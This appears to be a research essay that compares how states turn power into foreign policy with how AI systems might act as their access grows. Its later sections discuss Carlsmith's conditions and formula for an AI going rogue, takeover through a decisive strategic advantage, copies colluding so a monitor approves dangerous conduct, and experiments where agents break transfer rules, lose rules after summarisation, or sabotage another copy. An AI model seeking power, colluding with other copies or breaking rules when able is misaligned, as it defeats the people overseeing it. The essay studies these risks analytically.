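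Japanese peasants rebelled in 1873–74 against the government's reforms, including the land tax, the new schools and conscription. Tens of thousands of samurai rebelled in 1877 after losing their stipends and their right to carry swords. The government suppressed these rebellions. It relied on the land tax partly because treaties with the Western powers kept its tariffs low. It taxed landholders individually instead of through their villages, which had often organised resistance.

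Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, put China's revenue at about 30 million taels of silver a year in 1800 and barely more in 1890. These figures probably cover only the land tax, since they also write that customs on domestic and foreign trade supplied most state revenue by the 1900s. The court could perhaps have raised more, and one reformer, Huang Zunxian, thought revenue could increase five- or sixfold. But the court feared that higher land taxes would provoke revolts and that local officials would misuse the money. It is hard to say whether the court was unable or unwilling to raise taxes, because it was unwilling partly because it could not control the people who would collect them.

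Taliaferro's comparison therefore supports the premise about extraction. It also raises a problem of cause and effect, because state power itself needs explaining. Japan did not start with a stronger state but built one under foreign pressure, while China's central government lost power under similar pressure.

### Why the same threat built one state and weakened another

Koyama and colleagues attribute the divergence to the size of the two countries and the directions from which threats came. Their model treats a country as a line, with a threat at one end or both. A government chooses where on the line to put its base and how much strength to build there. Strength declines with distance from the base, and the cost of building it rises with the square of the amount built.

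Suppose a country 20 units long faces a threat of 10 at each end. A government's strength falls by 1 for each unit of distance from its base, and its cost is the square of its strength at the base plus a fixed 10. A single government based in the middle needs a strength of 20 to have 10 left at each border, which costs 20² + 10, or 410. Two governments based at the borders need a strength of only 10 each, which costs 220 in total. The table uses these invented numbers and leaves out the short undefended strip that the full model allows.

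| Length of country | Threatened from | Cost with one government | Cost with two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Both ends | 154 | 220 |
| 20 | Both ends | 410 | 220 |
| 20 | One end | 110 | 120 |

For most of its history China faced its main threat from the northern steppe, and a central government could be based nearby in Beijing. After 1840 Western navies threatened the southern and eastern coasts while Russia pressed on the land frontier, and in 1874 senior officials argued over which to defend first. Japan was small enough for one government to defend all its coasts, so centralising helped it. The model also predicts that the weakest states will collapse, and Korea and Vietnam did lose their independence. The researchers knew how these cases had ended before they built the model, so the match shows that their explanation is consistent with the history but is not much of a test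 of it.

Haym and Motin argue instead that a country that has long dominated its region finds it hard to give up the practices that seemed to make it dominant, while a weak country has less to defend. In the 1860s conservative Chinese officials believed that China could defeat the Europeans if it really wished to. The Empress Dowager Cixi did not allow railways to develop until 1889, and in 1898 a conservative coup cut short reforms modelled partly on Japan's. The court committed itself to reform only after foreign armies took Beijing in 1900. By then it could no longer rely on the provincial elites to carry out the reforms, and the dynasty soon fell.

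This extends Zakaria's premise about perceptions by suggesting which leaders will be slow to notice a change in power. But Haym and Motin think it is almost impossible to separate leaders' beliefs from elite unity, because they expect long dominance to affect both. China was also larger than Japan, not just dominant for longer, so comparing the two countries can't show whether Haym and Motin's explanation or that of Koyama and colleagues is right.

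In 1873 Saigō Takamori, a leader of the revolution, wanted to invade Korea. His colleague Ōkubo Toshimichi opposed him because the Western powers might intervene, and won the argument. Twenty-one years later, with a conscript army and a national tax system, Japan went to war with China over Korea. This is some evidence for Zakaria's theory, since Japan held back when its state was weak and expanded after it had grown stronger.

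But a defensive realist would also expect Ōkubo's caution about the West. The government did not always hold back, since it sent troops to Taiwan in 1874 and forced Korea to sign a trade treaty in 1876. Japan was never as safe as the United States of the 1890s, so its case can't show what a strengthening state does when nothing threatens it.

### Truman in 1947 and Mao in 1958

Christensen's study of the United States and China suggests that limited state power can make a country more hostile. Christensen traces the two countries' quarrel before 1972 to changes in the balance of power, whereas Rose explains that scholars had mostly attributed it to ideology, domestic politics or the psychology of their leaders. Truman in 1947 and Mao in 1958 each saw such a change and chose a long-term strategy that demanded peacetime sacrifices. Neither had enough of what Christensen calls national political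 power to impose those sacrifices directly. To win support for the main strategy, each therefore prolonged or manipulated a conflict with the other country, which was easier to justify at home.

Taliaferro and colleagues describe the result as overly competitive policies in secondary regions. Truman's main region was Europe, where he wanted to contain the Soviet Union. The April 1948 law that authorised the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, also authorised $463 million for the Chinese Nationalists, although the administration had little faith in them. In 1958 Mao was asking peasants and workers for enormous effort in the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of rapid industrialisation. That August his artillery began shelling Nationalist-held islands just off the Chinese coast, and the United States sent warships.

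A leader might want a conflict that has no value in itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government needs 10 units of resources for Europe but the public will grant only 6. A quarrel in Asia uses 2 units but alarms the public into granting 12, which leaves 10 for Europe. The government would not need the quarrel if it could take 10 units without asking, and would gain nothing from it if the public refused to grant more even when alarmed. If this is right, governments with moderate state power have the strongest reason to pick such quarrels.

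In Zakaria's account, the weak American state made fewer commitments abroad, but Truman's government had to add a commitment in Asia to get the one it wanted in Europe. The difference may lie in what Congress would accept. Truman could offer a harder line in Asia to members who doubted the value of aid to Europe, while Grant had nothing to offer the senators who opposed annexing Santo Domingo. Both theories can be right, because Zakaria's concerns how much a state does abroad and Christensen's also concerns where the effort goes.

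Mao's case is harder to fit into Zakaria's definition. No legislature could block him, so he had about as much decision authority as a leader can have, yet Christensen thinks he needed a foreign conflict to get people to work harder. Even a dictator's ability to extract labour seems to depend partly on willing cooperation. Rose describes the unpopular policy in both cases as mobilisation against the Soviet Union. That fits Truman better than Mao, who was still formally a Soviet ally in 1958.

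A liberal theorist could explain the American side by arguing that anticommunist voters and members of Congress pushed Truman into hostility towards China. Christensen replies that the administration used an anticommunism it had not created and stayed in control of it. Deciding between these accounts requires private records of what Truman's officials wanted in China before they needed votes for their policy in Europe.

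Christensen takes no position on whether growing power or growing threat usually drives an active foreign policy, so his work doesn't support Zakaria against the defensive realists. The American half of his evidence involves expansion as well as balancing, because containment brought the United States alliances and bases across Europe and Asia.

### Russia's revenue and the Baltic states

Götz's study of Russian policy in the Baltic is closer to Zakaria's, since it follows one country as its state grows stronger. As Borges and colleagues summarise it, the Russian government collected taxes badly from 1995 to 2003, business tycoons had a large say in its policies, and it was fighting to keep control of Chechnya. It could therefore do little about NATO's plans to admit Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

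The Putin administration then introduced a new tax code, removed tax concessions to the regions and reorganised the tax service. These changes, helped by oil prices, drove the rise in tax revenue from 9.2 to 24.5 percent of output between 1998 and 2006. Götz links the stronger state to a harder policy in the Baltic. Russia gave money and organisational help to friendly groups, increased its support for Russian-language schools and media, carried out cyberattacks such as the one on Estonia in 2007, and repeatedly violated Baltic airspace. Götz thinks Russia did not use military force because an attack would risk war with NATO.

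The sequence fits Zakaria's argument, but a defensive realist can explain it too. The Baltic states joined NATO in March 2004, so Russian leaders saw a growing threat while their revenue was rising. Russia also chose subversion over invasion more because of NATO's strength than because of its own tax system.

### From revenue to a modern army

Borges and colleagues object that Götz, like Zakaria and Taliaferro, writes as if governments automatically turn state power into military power. They argue that Russia's government did not do so. Its finances had recovered by about 2004, but in 2008 only 10 percent of Russia's military equipment was modern, according to the defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov. Russia beat Georgia in five days that August through superior numbers, but its officers had to use civilian mobile phones, and motorcycle couriers carried some orders. Borges and colleagues conclude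 that modernisation began only after this war exposed the army's weaknesses, and they set out a sequence of conditions.

| Step | What has to happen | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | A major incident, usually a war, calls existing defence policy into question | War with Georgia, August 2008 |
| Reassessment | Political and military leaders revise their view of what the forces need | The chief of the general staff criticised twenty years of outdated thinking |
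| Modernisation | The government pays for new weapons and organisation | Reforms from October 2008, and a 20-trillion-rouble weapons plan for 2011–20 |
| Battle-testing | The forces use new equipment in smaller conflicts | Crimea and eastern Ukraine from 2014, Syria from 2015 |
| Balancing | The state acts in full against the main threat | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 |

The weapons plan set a target of 70 percent modern equipment by 2020, and the official figure reached 67 percent at the end of 2019. Russian troops in Crimea tested a new field suit with built-in communications, and in Syria the navy and air force fired Kalibr cruise missiles in combat for the first time.

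The model resembles Zakaria's account of 1898, in which American leaders learned from defeating Spain that they were strong, and expanded. Russian leaders, however, concluded after defeating Georgia that their army was weak, and they spent money on it. Zakaria's theory barely covers leaders who find that they have the money but not the army.

Some of the evidence suggests that something other than the lack of a shock delayed Russia's military modernisation. Russia had announced weapons programmes in 2000 and 2006, and between 2003 and 2007 it had tried to replace conscripts with professional soldiers. All these efforts failed or fell well short. The leaders evidently wanted to modernise before the war with Georgia but could not. Generals and arms manufacturers may have frustrated them. That would be a shortage of state power by Götz's definition, which includes autonomy from interest groups.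 The war might then have mattered because it weakened opponents of reform, not because it changed the leaders' minds.

The article's measure of balancing also makes the last steps of its argument hard to tell apart. Borges and colleagues count a state as balancing if it increases relevant defence investment or takes military action against a threat. By that rule, Russia was balancing from 2011, before it tested the new weapons in battle. Their example of a shock outside Russia has the same problem. They write that Britain balanced decisively against Germany only after the invasion of Poland in 1939, but British arms spending had been rising quickly since the mid-1930s.

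They call the Russian case a plausibility probe, a single example that illustrates a theory and shows whether it is worth testing, and do not claim to have proved the model. They acknowledge that the Russian puzzle inspired the model and that one such case gives no grounds for generalising. Testing the model would require countries that gained state power without suffering a shock, to see whether their armies stayed backward.

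### Whether Russia balanced or expanded

Borges and colleagues describe Russia's conduct in Ukraine as balancing against the West. They rely partly on Putin's speech announcing the invasion, in which he compared Russia's position with that of the Soviet Union before the German attack in 1941. Zakaria distrusts such claims of self-defence. Balancing refers to a state's purpose and expansion to the result, so the same act can be both. The annexation of Crimea in 2014 added territory and secured a naval base, so it counts as expansion whatever Putin's motive.

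The Russian record fits Zakaria's theory better if it is treated as expansion. Russia's finances had recovered by the time it fought Georgia, but it had not yet modernised its army. Afterwards it recognised two breakaway Georgian regions as independent and kept troops in them. Stronger finances and a weak neighbour were enough to make this possible. Russia later annexed Crimea and invaded the rest of Ukraine with better weapons. The timing is consistent with a government that extended its reach as its means grew. But NATO declared in April 2008 that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members, so the threat Moscow perceived had also grown.

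### China since 1978

Research on present-day China has concentrated on how the government obtains military technology. Borges and colleagues discuss a 2022 article by Muhammed Can and Alena Vieira on military-civil fusion, a Chinese strategy that brings together state-owned arms companies, army-supervised research institutes, private investors and private makers of goods with both civilian and military uses. The strategy gives the government access to skills and capital that taxes and conscription would not reach. Borges and colleagues find the article vague about which foreign policies result, so it helps explain how the state extracts resources but hardly addresses expansion.

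China's public finances could provide a more direct test of Zakaria's theory, because the government's share of output fell while the economy grew several-fold. By official figures, government revenue dropped from about 31 percent of output in 1978 to about 10 percent in 1995. A tax reform in 1994 gave the central government a much larger share of total revenue, and by 2015 revenue had recovered to about 22 percent of output.

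China's foreign policy was mostly cautious while the revenue share was falling and became more assertive after about 2008, as state-centered realism predicts. But China fought Vietnam over reefs in the Spratly Islands in 1988, and in 1995, when the revenue share was at its lowest, it occupied another reef there that the Philippines claimed. Those operations needed only a few ships, whereas the artificial islands with runways that China began building on the reefs in 2013 cost far more.

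## Raw capability and usable leverage in AI systems

In 1885 the United States looked like a restrained country, but its overseas expansion in 1898 showed that this restraint was not a settled trait. Similarly, an AI system may behave well in a laboratory test or a narrow job and behave differently once it can do more. If a system's conduct can change as it gains power, developers need to know whether the change depends on its skill or on the freedom and resources it has to use that skill.

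The answer affects what a safety test can establish. If skill causes the change, one model's good conduct is weak evidence of how a more skilled successor will behave in the same job. If freedom and resources cause it, the same model needs new testing each time its operator gives it wider access. *Power seeking*, a paper on whether AI systems will tend to seek power, calls the question of which notion of "power" is relevant "important and under-explored".

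### What the two terms cover

Raw capability is what an AI system can do on a task when it has whatever the task needs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar definition by Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A low test score may therefore mean that the system lacks the skill or that it did not use it, and a government's low tax share is ambiguous in the same way. In a February 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates the problem of making a system able to do a task if it tries from the problem of getting it to try its hardest.

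Usable leverage is what a system can bring about given its access, permissions and resources, and the cooperation of others.

| Part of leverage | Little of it | A lot of it | Rough counterpart in a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools and networks | Replies in text only | Runs programs and uses the internet | Ships, officials, embassies |
| Money and computing power | A fixed quota | An account for renting servers and paying suppliers | Taxes and loans |
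| Permissions | Reads records | Changes or deletes records | Legal powers, such as dismissing officials |
| Freedom from approval | A person confirms each action | Acts at once, and people check a log later | Acting without a Senate vote |
| People or systems that act on its output | One reader who checks everything | Thousands of readers, or other programs, that follow it unchecked | Foreign governments that comply |

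*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities in an AI system's surroundings that let it affect the world. Permissions limit what a system can do with an affordance it needs. For example, an assistant that handles a company's email needs access to the mailbox, but the company can restrict it to writing drafts that a person sends.

An AI system's leverage can exceed its formal permissions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems can in effect make decisions even where people formally keep the final say. A bank may give a credit-scoring model no authority to refuse anyone, but if its loan officers always follow the score, the score determines who gets a loan. The bank could greatly reduce the model's leverage by having the officers check the scores, without changing the model or its permissions.

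The loan example also shows that there are different kinds of leverage. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) distinguishes "power to", the ability to bring about results, from "power over", the power one party has over another. A system that can rewrite a firm's files has "power to", while a system that decides who may borrow also has "power over" applicants. A single leverage score would hide this difference, just as a single score for state strength hides the difference between a rich government and an unconstrained one.

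Some researchers include access in the definition of capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. On that definition, a model loses capabilities when someone disconnects it from the internet. This suits risk managers, who need to know what a particular installation could do, but it merges raw capability with usable leverage, and the comparison with Zakaria depends on keeping them separate.

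Raw capability and usable leverage overlap even when they are defined separately, just as Zakaria's state power is a portion of national power. A skilled system can bring about more than a clumsy one with the same access. Researchers can still separate the effects of capability and leverage by changing one model's access or by putting a different model in the same job.

### Zakaria's premises applied to AI

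Zakaria's premises about states do not all apply equally well to AI. He holds that leaders, rather than nations, make foreign policy. In AI, a leader corresponds to a running system with particular instructions and access, and a nation's wealth corresponds to the skill of the underlying model. One customer may use a model to answer homework questions while another uses the same model to manage a firm's servers, so researchers have to study how the running system behaves.

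The premise about extraction and decision authority applies best to AI systems. A model may be excellent at finding security flaws, but it can't break into a distant computer without a network connection. A person who must approve each step can block the model, roughly as the Senate blocked Grant's attempt to annex Santo Domingo.

Zakaria also holds that leaders act on the power they think they have. Carlsmith made a similar assumption in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He reasoned that a system rationally trying to take over the world would need to see some realistic chance of success, and he assumed its estimate would be fairly accurate. American leaders may have needed a war to revise their estimate, but an AI system could revise its own in the middle of a task, for instance after finding a password in a file. Researchers can also raise a system's perceived leverage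 without changing its actual leverage by telling it that it has access it lacks, an experiment historians cannot run on a president.

The premise that states want more influence as their means grow was the hardest to defend for states, and it is also the hardest to transfer to AI. If it holds for AI systems, two hypotheses follow. The capability hypothesis, which parallels classical realism, holds that an AI system becomes more likely to seek influence as its raw capability grows, whatever its situation. The leverage hypothesis, which parallels state-centered realism, holds that it becomes more likely to do so when it detects that its usable leverage has grown, even if its raw capability has not. Seeking influence here means trying to get access, resources or freedom from oversight that the task does not require.

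| | Low leverage | High leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Both hypotheses: little influence-seeking | Capability hypothesis: little. Leverage hypothesis: more |
| **High capability** | Capability hypothesis: more. Leverage hypothesis: little | Both hypotheses: more |

Only two of the four combinations help choose between the hypotheses. One is a highly capable model with little leverage, which is common in laboratories, where developers test new models on isolated machines before release. If such a model keeps trying to escape its limits, that favors the capability hypothesis. Researchers have to count attempts as well as successes, because a confined system will usually fail. Zakaria faced the same difficulty with Grant, who tried hard to expand but gained nothing.

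Systems with little skill and a lot of leverage are also quite common, but most examples are no help in studying ambition. On August 1, 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $440 million. The software had direct access to the stock market and nobody approved its orders, but it wasn't seeking anything. The combination is a useful test only if the system can plan and take account of its own situation, so "low capability" in the table has to mean the weaker of two planning systems, not a system as simple as Knight's.

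Both hypotheses could also be partly right. If skill and access multiply, as national output and the share a government can extract do, influence-seeking would appear mainly where both are high. A test that started with both low and raised only one might then find almost no effect.

### Limiting power instead of capability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate AI's capability from its power. They argue that anyone asking how AI will affect the world should examine power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. They propose that society use auditing, monitoring and the security rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires, to keep capable systems from acquiring too much power.

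They also think that capability takes effect slowly. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, summarizes their account as a sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool's adoption by many law firms is diffusion. This is close to Rose's point that no perfect transmission belt connects a country's resources to its conduct abroad. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) similarly treats capability as a potential whose consequences depend on organisations, infrastructure, markets and governance.

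Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in fields such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's own checks but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Prospect cites the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. The clinic still employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made a prediction about their work that he has since withdrawn.

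The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view of power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, he points out, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Political power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Patel contrasts this with Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. One reader objected that other traits can matter without making intelligence unimportant, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute Patel's main point, since he claims only that the link between skill and power is loose.

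The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which progress accelerates rapidly once AI systems automate AI research, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply objects that replacing "intelligence" with "power" confuses matters. It argues that ranking Mozart against Einstein may be pointless, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this. This answers the complaint that intelligence is hard to measure, but it doesn't answer the point about power, because Mozart was also far more gifted than the archbishop who employed him and had authority over him.

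The team is more persuasive on diffusion. It argues that the boldest users of AI set the pace, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. One study it cites found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Many of these people used AI without a decision from their employer. The leverage a system gains when people act on its output can therefore grow without anyone granting it permissions. But both surveys date from 2024, and they measure use more than dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

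AI Futures Project also thinks that adoption by the general public matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies face little regulation and already use their latest models. AI Futures Project argues that once these companies have superintelligence, they can use it to remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. In Zakaria's terms, growth in national power would itself increase the state's ability to use that power. If that happened quickly, capability would again explain nearly everything, because leverage would follow after only a short delay.

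Other critics of Narayanan and Kapoor concede more. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035, but considers this the wrong question because AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Prospect's writer is sympathetic to their argument and worries only about the word "normal", which implies that AI systems behave in ways people understand. The writer's example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which for about a day in May 2025 brought up South African racial politics in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. That one edit altered what a very large audience read without changing the model's skill.

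Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges such surprises. Few observers expected people to form attachments to AI companions or foresaw the harm that flattering chatbots could do, and the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. These cases support their claim that effects don't follow from the technology alone. But their remedy of least privilege doesn't help when users put too much trust in a chatbot that has no privileges to restrict.

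The two camps later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that its aims may not match what its developers intended. They would therefore not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if its aims were bad, and would not let current systems control data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions by themselves. They differ on how long such limits will work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls other than alignment to help manage AI's effects, while the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Both camps therefore distinguish capability from leverage, but they disagree about whether anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining leverage.

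### When seeking power becomes rational

Carlsmith explains more fully why a system's behavior might change. His earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argued through a series of premises, including that some deployed systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage, and that some of this would grow until humanity permanently lost control. In the 2025 essay, he thinks he had described the incentives too vaguely. A system may have some reason to seek power and still have stronger reasons not to.

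Carlsmith now lists three sets of conditions for an AI system to "go rogue", which means seeking or keeping power in problematic, unintended ways. The system must make plans, act on them consistently and consider going rogue as one of its options. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. A program that has ten minutes to finish a coding task has little use for extra computers that take an hour to hack into. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions and that ordinary commercial development will produce more that do. He is much less certain that systems will meet the last condition, that going rogue must be the better choice overall.

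Whether an AI system tries to gain power illegitimately depends on its chance of success and on four features of its motivation. Satisfaction is how good its best legitimate option is by its own standards. Ambition is how much it values the power it would gain, inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing. Carlsmith illustrates these with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She likes her job well enough, has about an even chance of getting away with the theft, would have to lie and live under a false name, and fears prison.

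Carlsmith gives no formula and calls the framework far from perfect, but one can write a simple version of it. Going rogue is the better choice when

chance of success × (ambition − inhibition) − chance of failure × failure aversion > satisfaction

The table uses invented numbers, with ambition at 60, failure aversion at 30 and satisfaction at 10.

| Situation | Chance of success | Inhibition | Value of going rogue | Better choice |
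|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limits | 50% | 20 | 5 | Legitimate option |
| Looser limits, same motivation | 70% | 20 | 19 | Going rogue |
| Looser limits, stronger inhibition | 70% | 40 | 5 | Legitimate option |

The system under tight limits and the one under looser limits have the same motives, but someone who had watched only the first would have called it trustworthy. This illustrates the leverage hypothesis and provides a mechanism missing from Zakaria's theory. However, greater skill could also have raised the chance of success from 50 to 70 percent, so the calculation fits the capability hypothesis equally well.

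More leverage can also make going rogue less attractive. A system that gets the computing power it needs with permission has no reason to steal any. Its satisfaction in the formula rises, and if it rises fast enough, the legitimate option remains more attractive. Zakaria's theory doesn't allow for this, because he assumes that states with greater means always want more.

The framework suggests two kinds of safeguard, which Carlsmith calls option control, which shapes what a system is able to do, and motivation control, which shapes its goals. He thinks debates about AI safety dwell too much on extreme versions of each, such as controls that would contain any system, however hostile, or a system that could be trusted with unlimited power. Societies prevent ordinary crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to be perfect.

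Carlsmith attributes the traditional pessimism about AI to one special case, in which a system has what Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology large enough for complete world domination. A system that could easily take over by many different routes would have little reason to fear failure and could choose a route that did not conflict with its inhibitions, so even slight ambition would be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith considers this disturbingly plausible if AI progress is very fast, though he thinks other powerful AI systems, including earlier models at the same company, might stand in the way of the first superintelligent one. In less extreme cases, whether a system would try to take over depends on the details of its options and motives, and cannot be safely predicted from its skill alone.

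### A capable system may enlarge its own leverage

The analogy with states has several weak points. The most serious one for testing it is that capability and access affect each other. An AI system can use its skills to gain access directly, by hacking into a server or inventing a way to earn money. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances, and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* gives altering an agent's permissions as an example of a capability. A weak system can't do much of this, so access limits that held for one model may not hold for a more capable one.

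AI systems probably gain leverage more often because companies grant it than because the systems seek it. Companies give better systems more access because those systems can make better use of it. Skill and leverage then rise together across the industry, so a survey of existing products could not show which of them affected the systems' conduct. Sabet raises the same kind of objection in arguing that economic growth itself produced the stronger American state.

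Leverage can also increase capability, since access to the internet or to more computers lets a system complete tasks it would otherwise fail. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and regard strong artificial general intelligence, which could do virtually everything people do at least as well, as a joint property of a system and its environment. They think nobody will build it in a laboratory alone, because building it requires feedback from real use.

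Carlsmith uses the term "vulnerability condition" for a situation in which an AI system would have a real chance of successfully going rogue if nobody actively restricted it. Safety then depends on the restrictions, the system's motives or both. The condition may be local, as when a system could interfere with its own training but could not escape, or global, when humanity could permanently lose control if safety failed. Because the definition describes a system by what it would do with unrestricted leverage, it keeps capability and leverage distinct, though capability still determines how much the restrictions have to accomplish.

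### Whether AI systems want influence

Realists assume that states seek influence because they have long competed under anarchy. AI systems have no comparable history, so arguments that they will seek power usually rely instead on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many goals that a capable planner will probably seek it whatever its goal.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power, including models by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares from 2015 and by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish what the case for catastrophe requires. Carlsmith, who is far more worried than Thorstad, also thinks people often leave the idea too vague. In his scheme, the usefulness of power affects only ambition, and the other factors may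 outweigh it.

Beisner's objection to Zakaria, that capacity does not supply a motive, applies more strongly to AI systems. Zakaria could point to Seward, Grant and McKinley, who clearly wanted to acquire islands, but an AI system's motives depend heavily on its training, so two models with equal skill and access may have different ones. Developers try to shape these motives, though both sides of the normal-technology debate agree that developers can't yet do so reliably. An ambitious motive might also appear by accident. Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose idea of "harmlessness" includes preventing harm in the distant future, which would give it an unintended reason to care about long-term power.

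### Whether many copies act as one

A government has one president at a time, but a company can run thousands of copies of one model. If each copy could spend $100 without approval, 1,000 cooperating copies could spend $100,000, so measuring each copy's leverage separately would underestimate their combined leverage.

Carlsmith counts each running copy as a separate AI and asks what would make the copies cooperate. They might share the same long-term goals, or have different goals and strike a bargain. He thinks copies of one model are more likely than different models to share goals, but not certain to. Each might want power for itself, as clones of a selfish person would, and the company could monitor or cut off communication between them. But a flaw that makes one copy go rogue is likely to be present in the rest, because their motives are highly correlated even when they never communicate.

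This affects the common proposal to use AI systems to check one another. A monitor might recognize conduct as dangerous and still approve it if it was cooperating with the system it was supposed to watch. Using systems from two companies with different training methods would offer some protection, since one may stay loyal when the other does not. The closest parallel among states is probably a federation, whose strength abroad depends on whether its members will act together, but its members do not start out as exact copies.

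### Who sets the limits

Washington's limits came from the Constitution and an elected Congress with its own purposes, whereas most limits on an AI system come from outside it, from the company that trained it, the business that deployed it and the people who use it. A president could fairly complain that Congress had frustrated the government's policy. But when a person refuses an AI system's request for more access, the arrangement is working as intended, so calling the system "weak" does not mean it is defective. Gordon's remark that the framers of the Constitution meant to make war difficult fits AI safeguards better than it fits Zakaria's idea of an underdeveloped state.

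Because others set the limits on an AI system's leverage, an increase in that leverage is poor evidence of the system's ambition. The United States got its steel navy because Americans wanted one, but an AI system may get control of a company's purchasing only because a manager wanted to save time. A researcher who treated this as expansion by the system would be measuring the manager's conduct rather than the system's.

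The limits on an AI system can also change much faster than those on a nineteenth-century government. Congress took twenty years to repeal the Tenure of Office Act, while a business can give a system access to its bank account in a few minutes and withdraw it just as quickly. This makes the leverage hypothesis much easier to test than Zakaria's theory, because researchers can repeat the same task with and without the access instead of relying on historical changes. It also means that a system may move in a single afternoon from a situation its developers have tested to one they have not, and competing businesses will have a commercial reason to allow this.

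## Does the conduct of AI systems change as their leverage grows?

Experiments run in 2025 and 2026 bear on both the leverage hypothesis and the capability hypothesis, but most measured whether a system broke a rule to finish its task, not whether it sought influence the task didn't require. They are therefore better evidence of how a system's conduct varies with its means than of its ambition.

### The same model with wider access

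*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, by putting them in charge of transfers at a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get round the cap. In one version the model could only reply in text. In the other two it had a working transfer tool, and the bank blocked forbidden transfers in one and let them through in the other. The experiment had 1,500 runs in total, with the same prompts and rules in all three versions.

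When answering in text, Llama never advised breaking the rules, and Mistral did so in at most 18 percent of cases. When the models had the tool and the prompts described the transfer ambiguously, Llama attempted or completed a forbidden transfer in 85 percent of runs and Mistral in 76 percent. In one example, a model replied in text that it could not send $2,000, but with the tool it sent $1,000 twice. These results come from two older models doing a single task, but *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that all six models it covers sometimes refused a harmful request in words while carrying it out with a tool.

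*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent forgets its rules. When an agent's history grows too long, the software around it replaces the history with a summary. The experiment varied whether the summary kept the rules, whether a forbidden action was technically possible, and whether the task was urgent. The tasks were ordinary, such as sorting a mailbox where deleting messages was forbidden, and the agent could always finish in an approved way. Five models did six kinds of task five times under each of the eight combinations, for a total of 1,200 runs.

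No agent broke the rules where the forbidden action was impossible, which was inevitable because the researchers counted only completed acts. Where the action was possible, agents rarely broke the rules while the rules stayed in view, but they did so in 55 percent of runs when the summary had dropped the rules. In ten other kinds of task the rate was 62 percent, and it fell to zero when the researchers put the rules back and changed nothing else. Wider access alone led to few violations in these tests. An agent that has lost a rule may also break it without wanting more power, so the 55 percent rate doesn't measure ambition.

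In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) kept the permissions fixed and changed what the model could see. Two copies of a model each prepared a software release on shared machines. Each could cancel the other's work, although its instructions made it responsible only for its own. The list of possible actions either included or omitted this interference, and either stated what it would achieve or did not. The reward depended either on a copy's own result or on how far it beat the other. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which a copy interfered.

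| Reward | Interference listed | Payoff stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No | Yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
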